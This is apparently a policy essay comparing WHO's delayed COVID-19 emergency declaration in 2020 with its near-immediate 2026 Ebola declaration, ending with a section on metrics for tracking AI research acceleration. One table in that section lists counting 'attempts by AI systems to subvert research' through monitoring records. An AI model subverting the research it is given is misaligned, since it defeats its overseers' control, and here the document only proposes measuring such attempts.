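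The first reason has some force, because a declaration based on bad data can damage WHO's credibility. But a new respiratory virus that was severe in a quarter of confirmed patients was surely extraordinary, and better data could hardly have removed the risk to other countries. The legal test concerns how far a disease might spread, but the number of cases abroad measures only how far it already has. China's measures were not a reason against a declaration either, because an outbreak can be an emergency even when the state responds well.

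Members who complained about the all-or-nothing choice and wanted a middle level evidently thought that other countries needed a warning. Without a middle level, they chose the weaker option, even though the committee told all countries in its own statement to prepare for cases.

Tedros treated the committee's even split as advice not to declare an emergency, though the committee had not really advised him either way. Article 12 left him free to decide himself, as he later did over mpox. Neither of WHO's statements from January 2020 records whether China agreed that there was an emergency, so outsiders cannot tell whether China's objections affected his decision.

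### Beijing and the declaration, 24 to 30 January

The committee had offered to meet again in about ten days, or sooner if Tedros wished. He first went to Beijing with a senior delegation and met Xi on 28 January. They agreed that an international team of scientists should come to China, and discussed data and samples of the virus. Back in Geneva on 29 January, Tedros announced that the committee would meet the next day. He said cases were still rising and cited evidence that the virus was now spreading between people outside China.

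| What the committee heard | 23 January | 30 January |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases in China | 557 | 7,711 |
| Deaths in China | 17 | 170 |
| Other countries with cases | Four listed | 18 |
| Countries outside China with spread between people | None known | Three |

Confirmed cases in China had risen almost fourteenfold in a week, partly because doctors were testing more people. The committee now agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared a PHEIC that evening. The temporary recommendations included no restrictions on travel or trade. Nobody outside China had died yet. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) reports 83 cases abroad, while WHO's later timeline reports 98 and adds a fourth country with local spread.

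The statement attributes the change of mind to the growth in cases and in the number of countries affected. These were good reasons for greater alarm, but they do not show that the criteria were unmet a week earlier. The main new fact was that the virus was spreading locally outside China. Ryan had treated such spread as important on 22 January, but Article 1 does not require it for an emergency.

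There is a case for the trip to Beijing, since WHO could not enter China uninvited and Tedros came back with an agreement on an international mission. But China did not give final approval for the mission's advance team until 9 February, and the full team started work a week later. The Regulations did not require Tedros to see Xi before reconvening the committee, which could have met by teleconference while he was travelling.

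### Public praise and private complaints

AP obtained recordings of internal WHO meetings from January 2020. In the week of 6 January, officials complained that China was not sharing enough data to assess how well the virus spread or how dangerous it was to other countries, according to AP's report as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Recordings show WHO officials fumed about China's transparency about coronavirus*. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said at one meeting that WHO was getting information 15 minutes before it appeared on Chinese state television.

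Ryan told colleagues it was time to "shift gears" and press China harder. He thought WHO needed its own analysis, partly to protect China, because other governments would otherwise doubt what it said about spread between people and act on their own. He also feared people would blame WHO if something went wrong. AP found that China held back detailed patient data for at least two more weeks after the genome came out.

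WHO publicly thanked China for its openness. On 22 January Tedros told reporters that Japan, South Korea and Thailand could diagnose cases quickly because China had shared the sequence immediately. In its 30 January statement, the committee praised China's "commitment to transparency" and presented the declaration as a gesture of support and appreciation.

AP concludes that WHO was most likely using praise to coax out more information. WHO officials worried about angering the Chinese authorities and getting Chinese scientists into trouble. To protect its sources, AP would not give WHO the recordings or transcripts, so WHO did not answer AP's detailed questions. WHO said in a statement that its staff had worked night and day to share information equally with all member states and had spoken frankly with governments.

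The argument for praising China is that WHO could not compel it to do anything, and a public quarrel might have ended the limited cooperation WHO had. During January, WHO did get several briefings, a visit to Wuhan and the agreement on an international mission. A humiliated health minister may also stop taking WHO's calls, which would leave other countries with less information.

It is hard to show that WHO's praise of China led to any of this. The government laboratories published the genome because Zhang had done so first, and China's announcement on 20 January followed a rise in cases that it could not have hidden much longer. Perhaps China would have refused the visit to Wuhan if WHO had been blunter, but we can't tell from the recordings.

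The harm to other governments is easier to see. A European health minister who read that there was no clear evidence of spread between people had to decide whether China had looked carefully and found none, or WHO had not seen the data. WHO's staff knew that important data were missing, but its public statements suggested that China was sharing everything promptly, so the minister had good reason to believe the first, more comforting explanation.

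In mid-January 2020, WHO could have published a list of the information it still lacked, as it had done in its dispute with Tanzania four months earlier. It could have thanked China's doctors in the same statement while still telling other governments how little it knew, without insulting anyone. The need for cooperation was a good reason to be polite, and perhaps to stay silent on some points, but it did not justify telling the world that China had shared the genome immediately.

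### Two reviews, and the replies

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reported on the delay twice. Its *Second report on progress* (January 2021) found it unclear why WHO's emergency committee had not met before the third week of January 2020 or why it could not agree when it did. The panel judged that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully that month. It also considered WHO underpowered for its task, with little ability to check outbreak reports itself.

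By May 2021 the Panel had concluded more firmly that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January. It also thought WHO should have taken what it called a precautionary approach, telling countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people until there was evidence that it was not. WHO had instead followed its usual practice of basing its advice on the balance of existing evidence, which for a new virus tends to lag behind events.

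The Panel complained more broadly that the Regulations' step-by-step rules on verification and confidentiality slow WHO down, while news of an outbreak travels almost instantly. It wanted WHO to have the authority to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to investigate on site at short notice. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* notes that the Panel placed most of the blame on member states and avoided singling out any one country.

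*Panel concludes China, WHO should have acted quicker to stop pandemic* (Cheng and Keaten, 2021) gives a reason for caution about the Panel's independence. Tedros chose its two leaders, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, who both had earlier ties to WHO. The Panel's January report did not criticise WHO for praising governments that had performed badly. But the Panel's finding that the criteria for an emergency were met by 22 January was awkward for Tedros, so it was hardly covering up for him.

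A separate Review Committee, not the one that later advised on the amendments, examined how the Regulations had worked during the pandemic and also reported in May 2021. It considered the Regulations largely sound and put more of the blame on governments that had only partly applied them. It proposed a new public warning, the World Alert and Response Notice, which WHO could issue for events below the level of a PHEIC, with advice for countries. It also wanted WHO to be more open about the Emergency Committee's evidence and reasoning.

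The two reviews disagree about whether the rules or the people applying them were at fault. For January 2020, the Review Committee makes the stronger case on most points that the fault lay in how the rules were applied. The Regulations already required China to send timely laboratory results, allowed WHO to share what it had, and let Tedros declare an emergency on the basis of a risk. But the Panel is right about access, because WHO could not send staff into Wuhan until China agreed.

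WHO defends the date mainly by pointing out that its expert committee was divided on 22 and 23 January. It has also noted that there were fewer than 100 cases and no deaths abroad when it declared the emergency. The low number of cases shows that the declaration came early in the spread outside China, but it does not refute the Panel's point that the criteria were met sooner.

China rejects the charge of delay. Xi said China had always given information to WHO and other countries "in a most timely fashion". In a June 2020 white paper, the government dated its regular updates to WHO from 3 January, which is accurate but leaves out how much information those updates lacked. After the Panel's January report, the foreign ministry replied that China had been the first to raise the alarm and had acted decisively on incomplete information. The National Health Commission and the foreign ministry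 did not comment to AP. UN News' *WHO continues to urge China to share data five years after COVID-19* (2024) reports that WHO was still pressing China for data on the origins of the virus five years after the outbreak began.

WHO's sharpest critic was the United States. President Trump accused WHO of colluding with China to hide the extent of the outbreak, stopped American funding and announced on 29 May 2020 that he was ending the relationship. Tedros replied only that WHO wanted the collaboration to continue, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Cited False And Misleading Claims In Announcing U.S. Would Cut Ties*. American officials also accused WHO of ignoring an e-mail Taiwan sent on 31 December. The e-mail mentioned that patients were in isolation, which Taiwan has argued should have suggested spread between people. But it did not report any person-to-person infection, and WHO received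 the same news from other sources within hours.

The recordings are strong evidence against collusion, because officials conspiring with China would be unlikely to spend their meetings complaining that it told them too little. The milder charge that WHO's praise of China misled other governments is well supported. But Trump was in a poor position to make it, because he had publicly thanked China for its transparency on 24 January.

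### Three separate delays

The time lost before the declaration falls into three parts, each involving different people and rules. Some of the periods in the table overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan tells Beijing | 26 December, doctors report a family cluster to the city | 30 December, the city reports to national authorities | 4 days |
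| China first replies to WHO | 30 December | 3 January | 4 days |
| China's genome becomes public | 2 January, first full sequence | 11 January | 9 days |
| China sends detailed patient data | 11 January | 25 January at the earliest | At least 14 days |
| WHO alerts all governments | 31 December | 5 January | 5 days |
| WHO declares an emergency | 22 January, criteria probably met | 30 January | 8 days |

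The local delay was shorter than many accounts suggest. Xu dates the first known case to 8 December, but a handful of pneumonia patients in a large city in winter would not look like an outbreak. On 24 December doctors sent a sample from one patient to a private laboratory. Two days later they saw a family in which the mother had been to the seafood market and her husband and son, who had not, showed similar signs of disease. By 27 December the company Vision Medicals had assembled most of the genome, which resembled that of SARS, and warned Wuhan officials. Annex 1 requires local authorities to report such an event to the national level immediately, but Wuhan took another three days to do so.

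Local officials may have held back information in January too. Wuhan's official count of confirmed cases stayed at 41 from 11 to 16 January, while the province held its annual political meetings. If the city was hiding cases from Beijing as well as from the public, it caused some of the delay that appears to be the national government's. But the closed conference call of 14 January shows that national officials already knew enough to be alarmed, so Wuhan's secrecy cannot explain why they took six more days to confirm the danger publicly.

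China's slow reporting to WHO caused the most delay. Its first reply came four days after Beijing learned of the cluster, a day past the 72-hour limit in the Regulations. China took much longer to share the genome and patient data, which mattered more because other countries needed them to find cases and judge the risk.

If one accepts the Panel's view that WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January, WHO was responsible for at least eight days of the delay. One could argue for 17 days, counting from the first confirmed case abroad on 13 January, but WHO then knew of only 41 patients in China and had little evidence that the virus spread easily. The eight days are harder to excuse because by the end of the meeting on 23 January, WHO knew about the fourth-generation cases and the closure of Wuhan, and it did not need anyone's permission to declare an emergency.

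The outbreak became 100 to 200 times larger between 2 and 30 January, according to AP's figures, which draw on later data from China's disease control agency. At a steady rate, it would have doubled about every four days. That means it would have doubled while Wuhan delayed telling Beijing, grown almost fivefold during the nine days in which China withheld the genome, and grown about fourfold between 22 January and the declaration. These are rough estimates, because the real growth was less even, particularly after Wuhan was closed on 23 January. A faster warning would have prevented infections only where governments acted on it.

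## Does an earlier declaration lead to earlier action?

The harm from a delay depends on how fast an outbreak is growing. If cases double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of four days, an eight-day delay leaves four times as many cases.

How much the outbreak grew in the eight days between 22 January 2020 and the COVID-19 declaration depends on which published doubling time one uses. The earliest estimates were six to seven days. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, considered these too long because they relied on the few early cases counted in Wuhan or on the small number of infected people who had flown abroad.

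Sanche and colleagues estimated how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan from mobile-phone data on travel out of the city and the dates on which the first infected travellers reached 26 other provinces. Faster spread in the city should bring those arrivals closer together. This model and a second one, based on daily case counts outside Hubei, the province around Wuhan, gave a doubling time of 2.3 to 3.3 days. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* gives 2.5 days for Hubei itself between 20 January and 9 February.

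| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in eight days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Earliest estimates, slow end | 2.2 times |
| 6 days | Earliest estimates, fast end | 2.5 times |
| 3.3 days | Sanche and colleagues, slow end | 5.4 times |
| 2.5 days | Confirmed cases in Hubei | 9.2 times |
| 2.3 days | Sanche and colleagues, fast end | 11 times |

The last rows probably overstate what happened in China. China closed off Wuhan on 23 January, the second of the eight days, and the spread in Chinese provinces slowed over the following weeks. Outside China, few governments had restricted anything, so the virus could spread freely, but there were too few cases for steady doubling because one traveller might infect nobody and the next might infect twenty people.

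The formula gives the harm from starting control measures late. A late declaration causes the same harm only if an earlier one would have made governments act earlier.

### What earlier measures would have achieved

Several studies have estimated what would have happened if governments had acted sooner. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, studied England, which introduced voluntary social distancing on 17 March 2020 and a compulsory lockdown on 24 March. From hospital and laboratory data, they estimated that confirmed cases rose by about 21% a day before the measures took effect and by 6% a day under social distancing, then fell by 4% a day under lockdown. They then simulated both measures starting one or two weeks earlier, running each version 100,000 times.

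Acting one week earlier would have reduced confirmed cases as of 1 June from about 158,000 to 41,000, a 74% reduction. It would also have prevented about 34,000 deaths and shortened the lockdown England needed from 69 days to 35. Acting two weeks earlier would have reduced cases by 93%.

Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same result. At 21% growth a day, cases multiply by 1.21^7, or about 3.8, in a week. Removing that week leaves 26% of the cases, a fall of 74%. The study's main result therefore depends almost entirely on the early growth rate and on the assumption that the measures would have worked equally well a week sooner. That assumption may be optimistic, since people who don't yet know anyone with the disease may be less willing to stay at home. The estimate of deaths also assumes that the same share of patients would have died, though the share might have been lower with less crowded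 hospitals.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the effects of Wuhan's lockdown during COVID-19, China*, predicted the number of cases in each of 44 Chinese regions outside Wuhan from how many people arrived from Wuhan between 20 and 26 January and how many confirmed cases the region had by 29 January. They then changed the number of arrivals to estimate the effect of closing Wuhan earlier or later. Closing it three days earlier would have reduced the 30,699 cases in these regions by 31%, or by 49% if nobody had left. Closing it three days later would have added 35%.

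These effects are smaller than the delay formula predicts. At a doubling time of 2.5 days, a three-day delay should more than double the number of cases. The main reason for the difference is probably that Yuan and colleagues kept the second number fixed, so their model leaves out infections that an earlier closure would have prevented before 29 January.

*Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* covers Italy. Arnold and colleagues cite an estimate for the United States by Pei and colleagues.

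| Place | Measures start earlier by | Fall in cases |
|---|---|---|
| China outside Wuhan | 3 days | 31% to 49% |
| United States | 1 week | 57% |
| Italy | 1 week | 60% |
| England | 1 week | 74% |
| United States | 2 weeks | 89% |
| England | 2 weeks | 93% |

The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume that the measures worked and would also have worked if introduced earlier. Still, it is hard to dispute that a week's delay matters a great deal when cases are growing this fast.

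None of the studies estimates the effect of an earlier warning. In England, the effect would have depended on what prompted the British government to act. England introduced social distancing 47 days after WHO declared the emergency. If the government would have taken 47 days whenever the declaration came, a declaration on 22 January would have brought its measures forward by eight days and, at England's growth rate, cut first-wave cases by about 78%. But if ministers were waiting for British cases to rise, the earlier declaration would have made no difference.

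### The lost month

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that most governments did not act on the declaration, and it called February 2020 "a lost month". On 30 January, WHO's Emergency Committee advised that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. Only a minority of countries took comprehensive measures at that stage, and only a handful did so before they had a confirmed case.

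It gave two reasons. Many governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and because nobody was sure how bad the disease would be, waiting seemed less harmful than acting. For a health minister, closing schools in early February would have caused immediate and visible disruption, while the benefit would have been hard to see because the epidemic would have been prevented. If the virus had then faded, critics would have accused the minister of panicking, as they had accused WHO over influenza in 2009.

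The Panel also complained that the Regulations put more emphasis on what states should not do than on what they should do. For example, WHO clearly advised against travel restrictions, and a government could follow that advice by doing nothing.

Some governments that wanted to prepare could not get supplies. In early February Tedros warned of delays of four to six months for masks and protective suits, and by March factories were falling about 40% short of the need. Declaring the emergency eight days earlier would have given buyers little extra time compared with those delays.

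Others acted before the declaration. CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccine research, was sponsoring some of the first COVID-19 vaccine candidates by 20 January, when there were fewer than 600 known cases. CEPI existed to develop vaccines against new diseases and had money for it, so it didn't need to wait for an official emergency.

The Panel reviewed 28 countries and found that the ones that recognised the threat early did much better. China, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam all tried to stop the virus completely. Much of east and south-east Asia had changed its health systems after SARS and set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak. Better preparation, as well as earlier action, may therefore explain why these countries did well. The Panel acknowledges that it was judging with hindsight.

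Evidence about the public suggests the same. *Cross-Country Comparison of Public Awareness, Rumors, and Behavioral Responses* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared internet searches in 12 countries with the number of COVID-19 cases. Outside China, searches for "coronavirus" began to fall on 31 January, the day after the declaration, and stayed low until the virus spread in Italy in late February.

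People in Japan, South Korea and Singapore were an exception. Their searches for masks and hand sanitiser peaked around the end of January and followed the number of cases in China more closely than cases at home. Europeans and Americans showed little interest until Italy's case count jumped from 11 to 123 around 23 February. In India, Brazil and South Africa, searches stayed low until early March.

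Searches reflect public curiosity, so they are only indirect evidence of what governments were doing. Still, a government that wanted to close schools in February would have had to persuade a public that had largely stopped looking up the virus.

Hou and colleagues also found that searches in China for masks, disinfectant and thermometers rose sharply on 21 January, the day the health ministry first issued guidance on masks and hand washing. Chinese experts had confirmed on television the day before that the virus spread between people, so fear may have mattered more than the guidance. Hou and colleagues think the guidance had a quick effect, and frightened people plausibly respond better when someone tells them what to do.

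### Did the word "pandemic" work better?

On 11 March 2020, with 118,000 cases reported in 114 countries, WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. The Regulations did not then define the word, and using it created no new duties. The Panel reports that many people had not understood that a PHEIC was already the highest alert WHO could issue, and that pressure had grown on WHO to use the more familiar term. WHO said it was alarmed by both the spread of the virus and how little governments were doing.

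Countries acted quickly after the announcement. Arnold and colleagues list eight in Europe that imposed lockdowns between 12 and 16 March: Ireland, Albania, Poland, Spain, Serbia, Austria, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic* expresses the common view that the rest of the world "woke up" only with this announcement.

But Italy had locked down on 9 March, two days before the announcement. Its hospitals were filling with patients, and every European government could see this on television. The Panel mentions the word "pandemic" alongside rising local cases and crowded hospitals, and doesn't claim to separate their effects. Albania and Lithuania had at most a few dozen known cases when they locked down, so local spread alone can't explain their decisions. They might have been responding to the word "pandemic", the news from Italy, or what their neighbours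 were doing.

The word "pandemic" probably helped, if only because a minister could use it to justify unpopular measures. It would have been much less likely to have the same effect on 30 January, when nobody outside China had died. Governments that ignored a formal emergency declaration because the danger seemed remote could have ignored the word "pandemic" for the same reason.

The 2024 amendments created a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. If governments learn to act only on that, an ordinary PHEIC could come to sound reassuring. In May 2026 Tedros announced in one statement that Ebola was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. Both parts were correct under the Regulations, but a distant government could have taken the second as permission to wait.

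### Ebola in Ituri, May 2026

The 2026 Ebola outbreak tested what happens when WHO declares an emergency almost at once. It began in Ituri, a north-eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo with gold mines, a large mobile population and a long-running armed conflict. On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown, often fatal illness in the mining area of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days. According to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), response teams investigated, and on 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a less common relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. Congo declared an outbreak the same day.

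On 17 May, Tedros became the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC without waiting for an Emergency Committee. The committee agreed with him on 19 May, so waiting for it would have delayed the declaration by about two days. Formal temporary recommendations followed on 22 May.

WHO knew of only ten confirmed cases when its Director-General made the declaration, eight in Congo and two in Uganda, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. It had strong reasons to think there were many more. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, a much higher share than laboratories would expect if they were testing widely. The two patients in Uganda had both travelled from Congo and had no apparent link to each other, yet they turned up ill in the capital within a day of each other, which would be unlikely if the outbreak were small.

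WHO gave this uncertainty as one of its reasons for considering the outbreak extraordinary. In January 2020, some members of the COVID-19 committee had instead treated gaps in the evidence as a reason to wait. The 2026 approach makes more sense for an early warning, because when the known cases suggest a much larger outbreak, it grows while officials wait for an accurate count.

### Weeks of undetected spread

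The virus had probably been spreading for weeks before the alert on 5 May. PBS's *Rare Ebola outbreak poses low risk globally but worries mount* quotes Anaïs Legand of WHO's emergencies programme, who thought the outbreak had started "probably a couple of months ago". *WHO Declares DRC Ebola Outbreak a Public Health Emergency* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Africa CDC blamed extensive uncontrolled spread on a four-week delay in detection. Both estimates could be right, since an outbreak may begin with a few cases that no health service could reasonably be expected to notice.

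Local health workers did suspect Ebola, but they had the wrong test. Congo relied on GeneXpert, an automated machine that looks for pieces of a virus's genetic material. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that the machine's Ebola test, the one most widely used in past outbreaks, detects only the Zaire species of the virus, not Bundibugyo.

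Jean-Jacques Muyembe, the head of Congo's national laboratory, told Michigan Public (2026) that the first samples were tested on 30 April, five days before WHO received the alert. Those samples and later ones came back negative. Officials eventually sent samples hundreds of miles to Kinshasa, where a broader test found the virus. To Vima (2026) reports that some samples sent to the capital were badly stored and transported, and that traditional burials had spread the virus before anyone raised the alarm.

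A false negative can do more harm than no test. Without a laboratory result, Ebola would have been an obvious suspect after four health workers died, but the negative result gave officials a reason to look for another cause. Tanzania's government had drawn a similar conclusion from negative Marburg tests in January 2025, although in that case the test could detect the virus.

Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) says the early response was prompt but calls the undetected spread a collective failure of global health security. It suggests that a lack of money for disease surveillance after cuts in foreign aid was probably part of the cause. This is plausible, but a well-funded laboratory using the wrong test would also have missed the virus. More money would have helped only if spent on a broader test or on getting samples to Kinshasa faster.

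### What happened after the declaration

By 20 May there were 51 confirmed cases in Congo and almost 600 suspected ones. By then WHO had released $3.9 million from its emergency fund and sent staff and supplies, and Uganda had postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people. Machines that could detect the virus reached the affected area soon after the outbreak was known. WHO's *Decentralized testing speeds Ebola response* (2026) credits them with drastically shorter waits for test results. The committee still wanted researchers to check the new machines against standard laboratory tests, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

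The epidemic kept growing. At its second meeting, in August, the committee called the rapid growth in Congo "of grave concern". WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by 17 November, the date of the committee's third meeting. The virus was still spreading in 48 health zones, and Tedros kept the emergency in force.

WHO says worsening insecurity is the greatest obstacle. Fighting keeps health workers away from patients, and many patients never reach a treatment centre. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks before 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres, where relatives and neighbours may catch the virus while caring for the sick or burying the dead.

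There was also no approved vaccine or treatment for this species. A declaration can make a vaccine more urgent, but the research still takes time. The declaration led the secretariat of the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of an emergency, to start counting on 17 May (IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026)). The hundred days ended on 25 August. On 4 November, WHO announced that its experts had recommended adding two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo to a trial already under way in Congo (WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026)).

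Other countries have done much better. According to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee praised Uganda, which had found no new cases since 16 July, for controlling the disease rapidly. The virus later reached Kenya and Nigeria, and by mid-November both were partway through the 42 days without a new case needed to declare their outbreaks over.

This is the best evidence that the early declaration was useful. A PHEIC is mainly a warning to other countries, and so far no other country the virus is known to have reached has lost control of it. But Uganda might have contained the virus without the declaration. It started with two known patients in a capital city with intensive care units, while Congo had hundreds of suspected cases in a war zone. Uganda also found its first case on the day Congo confirmed the outbreak, two days before the declaration.

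### Where the time went

The delays came at different stages in the two emergencies. For the start of each outbreak, the table uses the first known case of COVID-19 and Legand's rough estimate for Ebola.

| Stage | COVID-19 | Ebola, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First cases to WHO hearing of the outbreak | About 3 weeks | Perhaps 6 weeks |
| WHO hearing of it to identification of the virus | 9 days | 10 days |
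| Identification to declaration | 21 days | 2 days |
| Declaration to major control measures | About 6 to 8 weeks in much of Europe | Days, though fighting has limited them |

For COVID-19, the longest delay came after the declaration, when governments mostly did not act on the warning. The eight days lost in January mattered less than those weeks of inaction, at least outside Asia. For Ebola in 2026, most of the avoidable delay came before WHO knew about the outbreak, so no rule about declarations could have shortened it.

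The delay formula gives a rough estimate of how much each delay mattered. Confirmed Ebola cases in Congo doubled about every 23 days on average between 20 May and 17 November. True growth was probably slower, because many people who were ill in May had not yet been tested. If the outbreak doubled every three weeks in the spring, waiting two more days for the committee would have added about 7% to the number of cases. At that rate, cases grew by about 39% in the ten days between the alert and the laboratory result, and quadrupled during six weeks of undetected spread.

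Declaring an emergency before the committee met therefore saved little time in this case. The precedent could matter far more in a faster outbreak. If cases double every 2.5 days, a Director-General who acts without waiting eight days for a divided committee could prevent a ninefold increase, provided that governments respond. Their response in February 2020 gives little reason to assume they will.

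WHO took more than four months to declare an emergency in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and only 12 days in 2026, yet the 2026 epidemic is still one of the largest Ebola epidemics on record. Early declaration was clearly not enough to stop the disease in Ituri. It may have kept the epidemic from becoming even larger, but nobody can observe what would have happened if WHO had waited until September.

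Comparing outbreaks by how quickly WHO declared them emergencies also cannot show that speed makes no difference. Directors-General choose when to declare an emergency, and they have most reason to hurry when an outbreak already looks dangerous. Fast declarations may therefore be associated with bad outcomes even if each one helps.

A better test would compare four dates for each government in each of WHO's nine emergencies: when the government learned of the outbreak, when WHO declared the emergency, when the country found its first case and when it took its first serious measures. If governments usually act soon after a declaration, even without cases of their own, earlier declarations should save lives. If they usually wait for local cases, as many did in 2020, WHO would gain more by helping them decide in advance how to respond to a declaration.

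## Who holds evidence of AI acceleration, and who has proposed health-style rules for it?

The few companies that build the most advanced models hold most of the evidence of AI acceleration, because they use new models in their own research before releasing them. Outsiders can test the released models, but public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) measure what a model can do, not how much it speeds up work on the next one, according to *When AI builds itself*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026.

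A company's own tests can also disagree with outside ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, described one such case in August 2026. Anthropic's benchmark results suggested that capabilities had begun to grow faster with its recent models, while those of Epoch AI, an independent research group, showed no recent speed-up.

### What a company could count

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking AI research automation and its effects. The table shows five of them.

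| Metric | How a company could collect it | What a change could mean | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power that AI systems use for internal work | Labels on the jobs sent to its computers | A rise: AI does more of the research | Customers are using less |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Its accounts | A rise: AI is replacing paid researchers | Larger training runs or dearer chips |
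| AI's role in major decisions | A survey whenever staff approve a large training run or a release | A rise: staff rely on AI's judgement | Answers are subjective |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Monitoring software and incident records | A rise: AI needs closer supervision | The systems misunderstood their instructions |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | Tests of older and newer models | A faster fall: progress is speeding up | Some improvements come from larger training runs |

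Suppose a company spends $4 billion of its $5 billion research budget on computing, or 80%, and a year later spends $9 billion of $10 billion, or 90%. AI systems may have taken over work that the company would otherwise have hired people to do, or the company may have paid for one enormous training run. The first metric helps distinguish between these explanations because it shows whether the extra computing went into training or into running AI systems as researchers.

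Companies already keep many of these records but have reasons not to share them. Chan and colleagues rate the use of computing power and AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive, since rivals could infer a company's resources and strategy from them. They recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals, and name the first four metrics in the table as promising candidates.

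A government that received only those four metrics would learn that AI was doing more of the research, but not whether the research was going faster. The fifth metric comes closer to measuring the pace of progress, and it is less sensitive, so companies could probably publish it.

Industry-wide totals would protect companies but could hide the change that matters most, a jump at a single company. If five companies of equal size each use 10% of their computing power for internal AI work and one raises its share to 40%, the industry average rises only to 16%, which could look like a small increase at every company. A body that holds the data in confidence would therefore need each company's figures, even if it published only the total.

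The figures would also arrive late, because many of the metrics record automation that has already happened. They may not track progress closely either. If AI did nearly all the research but people still chose its direction, that one human task could slow progress, and automating it might speed progress up dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate the figures for fear of regulation, so Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations check or gather the data.

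### What companies had published by December 2026

Some of this evidence is already public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures for how much of the company's AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee them and how the company divides its computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that AI systems completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Some of that rise may come from staff counting more work as needing only light supervision once they are used to delegating it.

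In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 of its models. This measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, the task language models are first trained on, and a lower loss is better. If a model gives the correct piece a probability of p, its loss on that piece is −log p, and the pretraining loss is the average over a fixed body of text. OpenAI used material from its own codebase that it had kept out of the models' training.

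Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

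The public didn't learn of the February break until November. Some delay was unavoidable, since it takes several models to tell a new trend from one unusually good model. But only OpenAI could see each result as it came in.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use loss to set common limits. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

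That omission can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An observer who watched only the loss would have missed that gain, and a company bound by a limit on loss would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

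Independent researchers can estimate a company's use of computing power from public information about its spending, as Chan and colleagues recommend, but these estimates don't show in any detail what the company uses that computing power for.

### An outsider with the private data

METR has come closest to holding evidence of AI acceleration in confidence. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

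Anthropic gave METR much more information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Using AI in AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR published the assessment on 5 November, and AP (2026) reported the doubled pace the same day.

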